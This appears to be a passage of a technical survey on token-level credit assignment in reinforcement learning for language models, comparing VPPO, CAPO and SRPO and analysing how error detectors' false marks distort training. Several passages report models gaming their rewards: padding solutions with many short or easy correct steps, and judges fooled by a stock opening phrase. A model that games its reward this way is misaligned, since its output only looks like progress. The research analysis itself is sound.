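4. A token's advantage is its value minus the group's mean, where each response contributes the average value of its tokens.

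The step scores serve only to find the first error, and their size does not affect the reward. Liu and colleagues argue that a score such as 0.7 is hard to interpret and often biased, whereas the first error has a definite position that researchers can check.

Liu and colleagues at first rewarded the whole correct opening, which led the model to split its work into ever shorter steps. In one example it used 26 numbered steps for a problem that took four under the final version of the method. If a long step contains an error, splitting it moves its correct parts into the rewarded region. This makes the penalty more precise but the solutions long-winded. They therefore exclude the last part of the correct opening from the reward, removing as many tokens as there are in the prompt. These tokens get a value of 0, like those after the error.

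Suppose each group has four responses of 100 tokens each, and the prompt has 20 tokens. Each wrong response has 40 correct tokens before its first wrong step. The reward therefore covers the first 20 tokens of a wrong response, the cut covers the next 20, and the last 60 run from the first wrong step to the end.

| Right responses in the group | Right response | Rewarded opening | Cut tokens and everything from the error on |
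|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| One | +0.675 | +0.175 | −0.325 |
| Three | +0.225 | −0.275 | −0.775 |

When all four responses are wrong, GRPO with outcome rewards provides no learning signal, but VPPO still separates the openings from the errors. When three are right, VPPO penalizes even the rewarded opening, because its value of 0.5 is below the group mean of 0.775. The 20 cut tokens are also correct, but they always get the same penalty as the error. So VPPO only partly limits penalties to tokens from the first wrong step onward. For one of their three models, Liu and colleagues raise any negative advantage on the rewarded opening to zero, but they still penalize the cut tokens.

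VPPO also keeps the advantages on shared text from canceling within a group. In the example with one right response, an opening that all four responses share gets a total advantage of 0.675 + 3 × 0.175 = 1.2 instead of zero. Training therefore reinforces a stock phrase that made no difference to the outcome.

### Results against outcome-only training

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on competition mathematics and tested them on eight benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem. One method they compared adds the average step score to the outcome reward. Another gives a wrong response more reward the larger its share of correct steps. Both then apply a single advantage to the entire response.

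| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 16.8 | 37.1 |
| GRPO | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 34.0 | 37.0 | 43.3 |
| Average step score added | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Share of correct steps rewarded | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

VPPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the third row is the closest comparison. VPPO gained 1.4, 1.0 and 1.5 points over that row. Most of the gain on the 8-billion-parameter model came from one competition, where the score rose from 6.7 to 12.9. The average gain on the other seven benchmarks was 0.3 points.

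The variant that never penalizes the rewarded opening is a better test of the shared rule. It beat the same GRPO baseline by 0.7, 0.2 and 1.5 points. On both base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, VPPO did better when it could sometimes penalize a correct opening. Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker models write worse openings, which should be less protected from penalties. They seem to have picked the better variant for each model using results on these same benchmarks, which would slightly inflate VPPO's scores.

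The other two uses of step scores were weak competitors. The method that adds the average step score put 80% of the reward on that average and only 20% on a correct final answer. The method that counts correct steps gives a wrong response with a share r of correct steps the reward

1 / (1 + exp(20 − 10r))

with the constants that Liu and colleagues report. Even at r = 1 this is only about 0.00005, so in a group with a right answer the partial credit disappears. In a group with no right answer, dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge these tiny differences to full size. The comparison therefore says little about moderate rewards for partial progress.

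The size of VPPO's reward, set by α, also affects the score. Qwen3-4B-Base scored between 35.3 and 35.4 with α at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. With α at 0.9, a wrong response with a long correct opening earns almost as much reward as a right one, and the model scored 33.0, below ordinary GRPO.

### Whether the opening is worth saving

Liu and colleagues also tested directly whether correct openings help. They gave a partly trained model 32 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, then sampled 32 continuations from the correct opening of each wrong attempt. On eight problems, all the original attempts had failed but at least one continuation succeeded.

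However, a problem with 32 failed attempts could get as many as 1,024 continuations. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 72% chance of failing 32 times in a row and almost no chance of failing 1,024 times. Some continuations could therefore have succeeded even if the openings had not helped. A fair test would compare equal numbers of continuations and fresh attempts.

The case is stronger on hard problems, as a theorem in the same paper shows. The theorem concerns a problem with H steps, two choices at each step, and only one correct path. A model that starts by guessing and learns only from complete solutions needs on the order of 2^H/H samples, because it almost never finds the correct path. With 20 steps, for example, there are about a million paths. If the model also gets a reward for the correct part of each failed path, the number of samples it needs grows only slightly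 faster than H.

The theorem assumes that the trainer always knows exactly where the error is. Its proof uses no penalties, since tokens after the error just get no reward. The theorem therefore supports rewarding correct openings, which is a different change from confining the penalty to errors. VPPO makes both changes together, and Liu and colleagues don't test a version that leaves the opening out of training.

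### A separate verdict on every step

*CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) judges the steps after an error separately. Its method, Credit Assignment Policy Optimization, splits a response at its blank lines and gives it, along with a reference solution, to a general-purpose language model with about 70 billion parameters. This judge lists the wrong steps. It is instructed not to mark a step as wrong merely because it uses an earlier wrong result, so in the hunter's problem it should list step 2 but not step 3. In the main experiments, the judge checks each response four times, and a vote decides which steps count as wrong. One version of the vote requires all four checks to agree, and another only half.

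Every token in a wrong step loses a fixed amount of reward:

R = C r − P e

Here r is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong, and e is 1 for a token in a wrong step and 0 otherwise. Xie and colleagues set C to 2 and P to 1. The table also shows the rewards for two larger values of P that they tried.

| Final answer | Step | P = 1 | P = 2 | P = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | +2 | +2 | +2 |
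| Right | Wrong | +1 | 0 | −3 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 | −2 | −5 |

With P = 1, any token in a right response has a higher reward than any token in a wrong one. With P = 2, a wrong step on the way to a right answer gets the same reward as a correct step on the way to a wrong answer. With P = 5, the wrong step gets a much lower reward than the correct one.

A reward of 0 for a correct step sounds neutral, but it isn't. CAPO normalizes rewards as GRPO does, but over all tokens in the group. Suppose again that one response in four is right, and that 20 of the 100 tokens in each wrong response are in a wrong step. With P = 1 the mean is 0.35, and the advantages are

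- +1.63 for the right response
- −0.35 for correct steps in the wrong responses
- −1.33 for wrong steps

A correct step in a wrong response thus gets about a quarter of the penalty on a wrong step. If three of the four responses are right, the two penalties are −1.49 and −2.52, so the correct step gets 59% of the wrong step's penalty. CAPO therefore penalizes steps more uniformly on questions the model usually answers correctly.

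### When the step penalty is too high

Xie and colleagues varied P on Qwen2.5-1.5B while keeping C at 2. The averages below come from the three mathematics scores they list for each setting. (The averages printed in the paper are lower, but they also put P = 1 first and P = 5 last.)

| P | Average on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.3 |
| 1 | 30.2 |
| 2 | 29.5 |
| 5 | 26.2 |

At P = 5, the model scored below 29.9, its average before reinforcement learning. During this run, its responses grew longer and its average reward per token rose, but its accuracy fell. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to write long sequences of easy, correct steps that did not lead to the answer.

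This can happen because a larger P can pull the group mean below 0. In the example with one right response in four, raising P from 1 to 5 lowers the mean from +0.35 to −0.25. A correct step in a wrong response still has a reward of 0, which is now above the mean, so training reinforces it whether or not it helps solve the problem. VPPO's numbered steps multiplied for a related reason. Checking that a step is correct doesn't show whether it is useful, and a model can always write more correct steps.

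With P = 1, CAPO did better than GRPO on all four models. The next table gives the average on three or four mathematics tests, using the better of the two votes for CAPO. The middle column shows GRPO with a judge's verdict on the whole response added to the answer check.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with a verdict on the whole response | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 13.4 | 13.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
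| Llama 3 3B | 21.6 | 21.2 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 31.1 | 34.8 |

The middle column is a useful control because it shows that access to a judge doesn't explain the gain by itself. But GRPO was a poor baseline on the two Qwen models. They scored 29.9 and 31.3 before reinforcement learning, so GRPO produced no improvement that these tests could detect. The learning rates were very low, 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest model, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the VPPO experiments. CAPO improved the models despite this, but a better-tuned GRPO might have closed part of the gap.

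When Xie and colleagues removed the reference solution from the judge's prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's average mathematics score fell by only 0.7 points, and its average over all tests hardly changed.

### Starting again from the error

In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) discard the text after the error and have the model write that part again. The model also finds the error itself, without a process reward model or a larger judge. For each question, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) works as follows:

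1. Sample responses, written in clearly separated steps, until one has a wrong final answer.
2. Show the model this response and ask it for the number of the first wrong step.
3. Keep the steps before that one and sample four new continuations from there.
4. Calculate each continuation's advantage within this group of four, and train on the new text only.
5. Train on four complete responses to the same question in the usual GRPO way.

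The failed response never gets a penalty. In the hunter's problem, the model would start again after "The hunter killed 12 cougars." If it calculates 36 wolves and reaches the right total in one of the four continuations, that continuation gets an advantage of +1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each. All four start from the same text, so any difference in outcome must come from the new tokens.

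Every token in a failed continuation still gets the same penalty. If the model writes "3 * 3 = 9" again and then adds correctly, the addition gets −0.58 too. Restarting shortens the penalized text but doesn't identify the bad token in it. Excluding the kept steps from the update also changes little, because the advantages on this shared text would largely cancel.

Samanta and colleagues give a theoretical reason to choose the restart point carefully. They compare restarting at random points in the model's responses with restarting only at points where a different choice would improve the expected outcome by at least a set amount. An error-free oracle identifies these improvable points. If they make up a share p of all points, using the oracle multiplies the number of samples needed for an update by p² and the guaranteed improvement per update by 1/(2p). If one point in ten is improvable,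 an update needs a hundredth of the samples and has five times the guaranteed improvement. The result covers a single update of an idealized algorithm, and a model that looks for its own errors is much less reliable than the oracle.

Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo 3 7B on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten sets of mathematics, science and commonsense questions. Against GRPO and three other methods, SRPO had the best result on seven of the ten sets for Qwen and six for OLMo. A control that restarts from a random step did about as well as GRPO overall.

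Oddly, every method left Qwen slightly below its untrained score of 26.0 on olympiad problems, the kind used in training, with SRPO at 25.5 and GRPO at 25.0. On physics questions, SRPO raised Qwen's score from 26.6 to 45.5. But random restarts raised it to 39.8, so most of that gain didn't depend on finding the error. The physics scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 12 points over three runs.

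A test on 383 programming problems gives clearer evidence that the restart point matters. SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times as fast and finished with a higher pass rate, while random restarts did no better than GRPO. Because training and testing used the same problems with different unit tests, the experiment shows that OLMo learned these problems faster, but not that it became better at new ones.

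### Harmless words in wrong steps

VPPO and CAPO penalize every token in "He killed 3 * 3 = 9 wolves" equally, although only the second "3" is wrong. A trainer could combine either method with the token weights described earlier.

VPPO also penalizes far more than the first wrong step. Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong responses from training and found that, on average, 34% of the steps came before the first error. VPPO therefore penalizes about two thirds of the steps, in addition to the tokens lost to the cut. In 12% of the responses, the first step was wrong, so the penalty is uniform. These figures depend on the process reward model, which tends to flag errors too early, so the true share of steps before the first error is probably higher.

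CAPO can spare a correct step that follows an error, so it penalizes less of the harmless text. But this requires a harder judgment. In the hunter's problem, "12 + 9 = 21" is correct arithmetic but a wrong count of the animals, and a judge has to decide whether to assess the arithmetic or the count.

### Errors flagged too late

A late flag causes different problems under each method. In the earlier medical example, step 2 introduced an unsupported claim, but the error became visible only in step 5. Suppose the checker flags step 5 in a wrong response.

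| Method | Step 2, where the error began | Step 5, where it became visible |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Full penalty | Full penalty |
| VPPO | Usually a reward, unless the cut reaches it | Full penalty |
| CAPO | Same treatment as a correct step | Larger penalty |
| SRPO | No training | Replaced by new text |

Late flags do the most harm in VPPO, because they can make training reinforce the original mistake, which even a uniform penalty would have suppressed. Liu and colleagues recognize this danger and chose a threshold at which early flags outnumber late ones by more than three to one. An early flag penalizes some correct steps before the real error, but outcome-only GRPO would penalize those steps too.

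If SRPO restarts too late, all four continuations build on text that contains the original error. If they all fail, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. If one succeeds by correcting the error, training rewards the correction, which may be useful. The main drawback is the computation used on continuations that were unlikely to succeed.

SRPO also depends on the model identifying an error it has just made, which is easiest when the error was a slip. A model that consistently gives Sydney as the capital of Australia will probably place the mistake in some other step, and the restart will then keep "Sydney" or replace correct text.

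## What happens when the wrong token is blamed

Any method that penalizes only some tokens needs a detector to decide which tokens are at fault. The detector may be a human reader, a program or a model. It can mark a harmless token as bad (a false positive) or fail to mark a bad one (a false negative).

### Ten false marks for four correct ones

Suppose 5 of a response's 200 tokens are bad, and a detector marks 80% of the bad tokens and 5% of the harmless ones. On average, it marks 4 bad tokens and 9.75 harmless ones, so about 71% of its marks are wrong. This share is high despite the low false-positive rate because there are 39 harmless tokens for every bad one. In a response with no bad tokens, all its marks would be wrong.

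| | Uniform penalty | Mask, same penalty per token | Mask, same total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each marked token | 1 | 1 | 14.5 |
| Total on harmless tokens | 195 | 9.75 | 142 |
| Total on bad tokens | 5 | 4 | 58 |

The mask cuts the number of wrongly penalized tokens from 195 to about 10. But if the trainer keeps the total penalty at 200, for example by averaging the loss over marked tokens only, each marked token receives about 14.5 times as much as before. The total penalty on harmless tokens then falls by only 27%, and what remains is concentrated on about ten of them. A trainer can also move towards this result by raising the learning rate to compensate for a weaker signal, as Lin and colleagues did for cDPO.

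How much a false mark hurts also depends on the loss. At 14.5 times the normal strength, a harmless "of" with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of 0.15 under negative likelihood and 14.4 under unlikelihood. A rare harmless word with a probability of 0.02 gets a push of 14.3 under negative likelihood and 0.29 under unlikelihood.

The worst false positive is one that marks the right answer. If the detector marks "Canberra" in the four-city example, Targeted Negative Training sets target probabilities of 0.50 for "Melbourne", 0.375 for "Sydney" and 0.125 for "Perth", so it trains the model to name a wrong city every time.

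### What becomes of a missed error

The harm from a false negative depends on how the method treats unmarked tokens. Suppose the original model gave a bad token a probability of 0.30, other updates have since lowered it to 0.20, and the detector misses the token. With every strength set to 1, the next push on its logit is as follows.

| Treatment of unmarked tokens | Push on the missed error | Example |
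|---|---|---|
| Penalized like the rest | −0.80 | Uniform negative likelihood |
| Ignored | 0 | SePO |
| Held to the original model | +0.10 | Targeted Negative Training |
| Trained as good text | +0.80 | Training with Annotations |

Ignoring a missed error leaves its probability roughly unchanged. Keeping the model close to the original on that error undoes any reduction in its probability from other examples. Training on the error as good text reinforces it as strongly as a uniform penalty would have suppressed it. Training with Annotations also rewards all the text before the first marked error, so if the annotator misses an early error, the model is rewarded for that error and everything after it up to the next mark.

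Training unmarked tokens as good text can even reinforce an error that the detector often catches. Suppose the same error appears in stored responses to many similar prompts, and the detector catches a random share r of these cases. If the penalty on marked tokens is a times as strong as the reward for unmarked ones, the average push on the error's logit is

(1 − p)(1 − r − ar)

The average push is negative only if r is greater than 1/(1 + a). With equal strengths, the detector has to catch more than half of the cases. If it catches 40%, the average push is +0.2(1 − p), and training makes the error more common. With a penalty four times as strong, the average push is zero when the detector catches a fifth of the cases. With fresh samples, any recall above zero lowers the error's probability on average, because the other words the model writes at the same position also count as good text,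 and reinforcing them makes the error less likely.

A missed error can also gain probability from an error that the detector caught. Zhang and colleagues warn that Targeted Negative Training could make unflagged bad words more common, although they give no figures. If a model gives one insult a probability of 0.60 and another 0.10, and the detector flags only the first, their formula sets the target probability for the second at 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. The unflagged insult can gain more when the flagged one had a higher probability to begin with.

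### Random errors and systematic errors

A detector that makes its mistakes at random does much less lasting damage than one that always makes the same mistake. Take the earlier solution in which the model writes "So" with probability 0.7 and "Thus" with probability 0.3, and both are harmless. Let qᵥ be the chance that the detector marks token v when the model writes it, and q̄ the average of these chances over the model's choices. If the trainer penalizes marked tokens with strength a under negative likelihood, the average push on the logit of v for each fresh sample is

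−a pᵥ (qᵥ − q̄)

If the detector marks each word 5% of the time, qᵥ equals q̄ and the average push is zero. If it marks "So" 30% of the time and never marks "Thus", q̄ is 0.21 and the average push on "So" is −0.063a. The difference between these two cases becomes large over many samples, as the next table shows for fixed probabilities.

| Samples | Both words marked 5% of the time | Only "So" marked, 30% of the time |
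|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0, with a typical deviation of 1a | −6.3a |
| 10,000 | 0, with a typical deviation of 10a | −630a |

More data helps against random false positives but makes systematic ones worse. If a detector always flags one harmless word, the model learns to avoid that word.

The program that marked hallucinations for Targeted Negative Training had a bias of this kind. It marked some names that were missing from the article but easy for a reader to infer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, it marked "UK" in a summary of a news story about election fraud in London. In another, about cancelled Aer Lingus flights, it marked "UK" and "Republic of Ireland". After training, the model wrote "the two countries" with one version of the method and "from the country to the mainland" with another. The new summaries avoid the marked names, but they are vaguer, and the second makes little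 sense. We can't tell from two examples how common this was.

Systematic errors can also favour a particular phrase. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which language models acting as judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with "Let's solve this problem step by step". Training against such a judge would reward the model for writing that opening.

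Random false positives cancel only when the samples are fresh. In stored data with one response per prompt, the example detector puts an average weight of 0.05 on harmless tokens and 0.80 on bad ones, which equals a uniform penalty of 0.05 on every token plus an extra 0.75 on the bad ones. Random false negatives only weaken this extra penalty. But if the detector always misses one type of error, errors of that type receive at most the uniform penalty.

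Running a detector several times can show whether its errors are random. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters judge whether their own answers were right, using either one check or nine.

| Rule for calling an answer wrong | Wrong answers caught | Right answers spared |
|---|---|---|
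| One check | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Any of nine checks | 94.6% | 30.9% |
| Most of nine checks | 70.2% | 69.9% |
| All nine checks | 34.7% | 94.6% |

The majority vote of nine checks did only slightly better than a single check. If each check had the same independent chance of being right, the majority would have caught about 88% of wrong answers and accepted 86% of right ones. Some of the shortfall could come from averaging over models of different ability, but most of it suggests that each model repeatedly misjudges the same answers. These verdicts concern whole answers, but CAPO's vote among four checks by the same judge probably has the same weakness. A stricter vote reduces false positives but adds false negatives, and it doesn't remove the errors that the checks share.

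### How accurately detectors find errors

A detector's precision is the share of its marks that are right, and its recall is the share of bad text that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The example detector has a precision of 29%, a recall of 80% and an F1 of 43%.

The toxicity tagger behind Targeted Negative Training reached an F1 of 65.8% on test comments and 59.5% on validation comments. The test score could come from precision and recall both near 66%, from 90% precision and 52% recall, or from the reverse. With 90% precision and 52% recall, the tagger would penalize few harmless words but miss almost half of the toxic ones. F1 alone therefore doesn't show whether the tagger is more likely to penalize harmless words or miss toxic ones.

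Zhang and colleagues also used the tagger to measure the model's toxicity after training, so the results don't count toxic words that the tagger missed. In the version with the lowest score, the share of toxic replies fell from 8.2% to 1.0%, a reduction of 87%. Suppose that precision and recall were both 66%, that these rates also held for whole replies, and that training didn't change the missed replies. The tagger would then have missed toxic replies amounting to about 2.8% of all replies, both before and after training, and the true share would have fallen from 8.2% to about 3.5%, a reduction of 57%.

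A general-purpose model did much worse at marking translation errors. In Training with Annotations, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a translation to check, along with other translations of the same text in which professionals had marked the errors. Compared character by character with new human marks, Gemini's marks had a precision of 14.3%, a recall of 28.8% and an F1 of 19.1%. Marking text at random would give a precision equal to the share of text that is wrong, which was between 11% and 14% in the competition translations, so Gemini may have been hardly better than chance. The comparison is rough because those shares count tokens rather than characters and come from other systems' translations. Zhang and colleagues use the result to argue for training on existing human marks instead of having a model mark fresh output, though newer models may mark errors more accurately.

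#### Errors in a model's own reasoning

Samanta and colleagues also tested whether models can find the first error in their own wrong solutions. The model either wrote its solution as ordinary text and then had to quote the wrong passage, or wrote one separate step at a time and then had to give the number of the wrong step. They measured how often the text before the chosen point was free of errors.

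With ordinary text, 41.7% of these openings were clean. In the other 58.3%, the model chose a point after the first error. With separate steps, Samanta and colleagues report that 60% to 80% were clean. Suppose a trainer rewarded everything before the model's chosen point, as VPPO does with most of a correct opening. The rewarded text would contain an error in 58.3% of failures with ordinary text and in 20% to 40% of those with separate steps.

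The gap between the two formats is less certain than it looks. Only 33.5% of the ordinary solutions had usable positions from both the model and the reference, because the quotes often failed to match the text. The reference also combined the judgments of three other models rather than coming from a human reader. All three chose the same step in 51% of structured solutions, and when they disagreed, the reference used the earliest step. If that step was too early, a correct choice by the tested model would count as late.

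Having no errors before the blamed step doesn't mean that the model found the error, since a model that always blamed its first step would score perfectly on this measure. The larger models did not do this. The steps they blamed clustered around the reference step, while smaller models more often blamed a step that was too late.

The same group's study of restarts found that the model chose steps less accurately on programming problems. The trained OLMo model's solutions averaged about 17 steps, and about half the time it chose a step at or before the first error, as located by Claude Opus 4.5. A random choice could do as well if the first error fell, on average, in the middle of the solution. At least one of four new continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the opening was free of errors, compared with 16.3% when it contained the first error. Samanta and colleagues call localization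 the main bottleneck, although the model may also find its errors more easily on easier problems, which it is more likely to solve anyway.

#### Scores that stay low after the error

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier to score each token of a solution. They label every token positive if the solution's final answer is right and negative if it is wrong, so many tokens are mislabeled, including those in correct steps of solutions with wrong answers.

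The classifier can still learn something, probably because correct openings occur in both groups and their labels partly cancel. To test the classifier, Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the largest drop in score between consecutive tokens. The last two columns show the accuracy of models trained on either every token's score or only the last token's.

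| Model | Drop within one token of the error | By chance | GSM8K, scores from every token | GSM8K, last score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% | 11.4% | 38.4% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 12.1% | 64.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0% | 11.7% | 89.6% | 90.4% |

The classifier found the planted errors far more often than chance, but its training data also included deliberately corrupted solutions, so natural errors may be harder for it to find. In one example with a natural error, the score dropped at the first wrong step and the penalties then spread to later tokens. The classifier scores each token together with its prefix, and a prefix that contains an error occurs mostly in wrong solutions. If a trainer used these scores as token weights, correct steps after an error would be systematically penalized. Penalizing only the tokens where the score drops suddenly would avoid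 this.

Using the scores from every token gave the best results in only one of nine combinations of model and task, while using the last score alone was best in seven. Fanconi and colleagues say this is because scoring every token amplifies the classifier's mistakes. But their training averages the scores over a response and gives all its tokens the same advantage. The result therefore shows that averaging many unreliable scores can give a poor score for the whole response, but it doesn't test penalties on individual tokens.

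### Tests with random marks and weights

Researchers can measure how much a detector's choices matter by replacing them with random ones. In tests by Hu's, Dutulescu's and Kreutzer's groups, random selection scored below both uniform treatment and the method's own selection, though only slightly in Kreutzer's. Random weights that average 1 should push the model in the same average direction as uniform weights, so most of the damage must come from added noise. If a mask keeps each token with probability q and multiplies its penalty by 1/q, the variance of the total push grows by a factor of about 1/q when the pushes on different tokens are independent. In the example with 14 marks, that factor is 14.5, so a trainer would need about 14.5 times as many samples to get an equally reliable update. Random weights also prevent the pushes on openings shared by good and bad responses from canceling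 exactly.

Random restarts did about as well as GRPO overall, but training with them can be unstable. Samanta and colleagues found large differences between runs with OLMo 3 7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

| Training of OLMo 3 7B | Average of three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.3 | 0.6 |
| Random restarts | 56.9 | 25.7 |
| Self-chosen restarts | 74.8 | 1.0 |

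With Qwen2.5-14B on the same questions, random restarts beat GRPO by 77.7 to 66.1, and it was GRPO that varied widely between runs.

Deliberate selection also did better than random selection in Deng and colleagues' control, which measured likelihood rather than accuracy. All of these tests replace the entire selection, so they don't show how accurate a detector needs to be. To show that, an experiment would have to add wrong marks in steps and keep everything else fixed. Petrushkov and colleagues came close to this. When they made half of the selected words wrong, they lost the whole benefit of feedback, but their marks showed which words to reward, not which to penalize. Zhang and colleagues leave the effect of annotation quality on Training with Annotations to future work.

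Two experiments varied the information available to the detector. CAPO did almost as well when its judge no longer saw a reference solution, but Chen and colleagues' method did better when the detector saw a full solution than when it saw only the final answer. Neither experiment measured how many tokens the detector got wrong in each condition, so we can't tell from them how much a given error rate hurts performance.

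More accurate labels don't necessarily make better training data. For the toxicity task, Zhang and colleagues compared training on the model's own replies, marked by the tagger, with training on existing comments from a dataset with labeled toxic spans. The tagger had learned from the same dataset and made many mistakes. The researchers used the area under a curve to measure how well the updated model stayed close to the original at each level of toxicity reduction. The targeted methods scored 73.9 with the model's own replies and 41.9 with the existing comments. Training on text the model writes seems to have mattered more here than accurate marks. The result may be biased toward the tagger's marks, because the same tagger also scored the outcome.

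### Remedies for unreliable marks

Soft weights reduce false positives if the detector assigns lower probabilities to the marks that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose it marks 14 tokens, giving four an 80% chance of being bad and ten an 8% chance. If these estimates are accurate, 4 of the 14 tokens are bad on average.

| Weight on marked tokens | Total on bad tokens | Total on harmless tokens | Share on bad tokens |
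|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every mark | 4.0 | 10.0 | 29% |
| The estimated chance | 2.6 | 1.4 | 66% |

If the detector gave all 14 tokens the same 29% chance, soft weights would reduce the penalty on each equally and leave the share at 29%. They also don't help with an error that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence. For methods that train unmarked tokens as good text, a simple safeguard is to give doubtful tokens neither a reward nor a penalty.

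A floor on the penalty, as in GAW-PO, protects against false negatives by giving every token in a bad response at least a small weight. In the response with 5 bad tokens, a floor of 0.25 would give the missed error a quarter of the full penalty. But it would also raise the total penalty on the many harmless tokens from 9.75 to 56. A floor makes more sense with fresh samples than with stored responses, because penalties on tokens that don't affect the outcome tend to average out with fresh samples but accumulate with stored ones.

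A third remedy corrects the weights for known error rates. Cai and colleagues developed it for verifiers that judge whole answers. They cite an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were in fact right. If the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are known, a simple formula gives a corrected reward that is right on average. The same algebra would work for token marks. If r is the detector's recall, f the share of harmless tokens it marks, and m is 1 for a marked token and 0 for an unmarked one, the corrected weight is

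w = (m − f) / (r − f)

For the example detector, with r = 0.80 and f = 0.05, a marked token gets a weight of 1.27 and an unmarked one gets −0.07. The negative weight is a small reward that offsets the penalties from false marks. The average weight is exactly 1 for bad tokens and 0 for harmless ones.

The correction becomes unusable when the detector is poor, because r − f is then close to zero. If 11% of the text that Gemini checked was wrong, its recall of 0.29 corresponds to an f of about 0.21. A marked token would get a weight of 10.5, and every unmarked token would get a reward of 2.8. The weights would still be right on average, but they would add a lot of noise.

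Cai and colleagues also propose a correction that needs only one error rate and avoids the division. Applied to tokens, it gives marked tokens a weight of 1 − f (here 0.95) and unmarked ones a weight of −f (here −0.05). Harmless tokens again average 0, and bad ones average 0.75. Cai and colleagues estimate the rate they need by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers during training. They report that both corrections improved mathematical reasoning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and that the second was more stable under heavy noise.

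GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any correction that only rescales and shifts the rewards. If a verifier gives four answers rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are +1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others, with or without such a correction. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections directly to the advantages.

*AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) estimates, without relying on anyone's marks, how much training on each token would help with a small set of held-out examples and keep the model close to its original state. It then masks the tokens with the lowest values in both responses of a DPO pair. The cutoff applies to a whole batch, so a response with few useful tokens can receive few penalties, whereas SePO always penalizes 30% of the tokens. DPO's fading factor is still calculated from the complete responses,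 so a wrongly masked token doesn't change how soon the penalty fades. The estimates have their own errors because they use only the last few layers and leave out part of the model's attention mechanism.

Cai and colleagues' formulas assume that the error rates are the same for all content, but the hallucination program's error rates are different for names. A trainer could estimate separate rates for names, numbers and other words. But if a detector marks "UK" whether it is right or wrong, r and f are equal for that word, and the first formula would divide by zero. The mark then doesn't show whether the word is an error, so the trainer needs a different detector for it.
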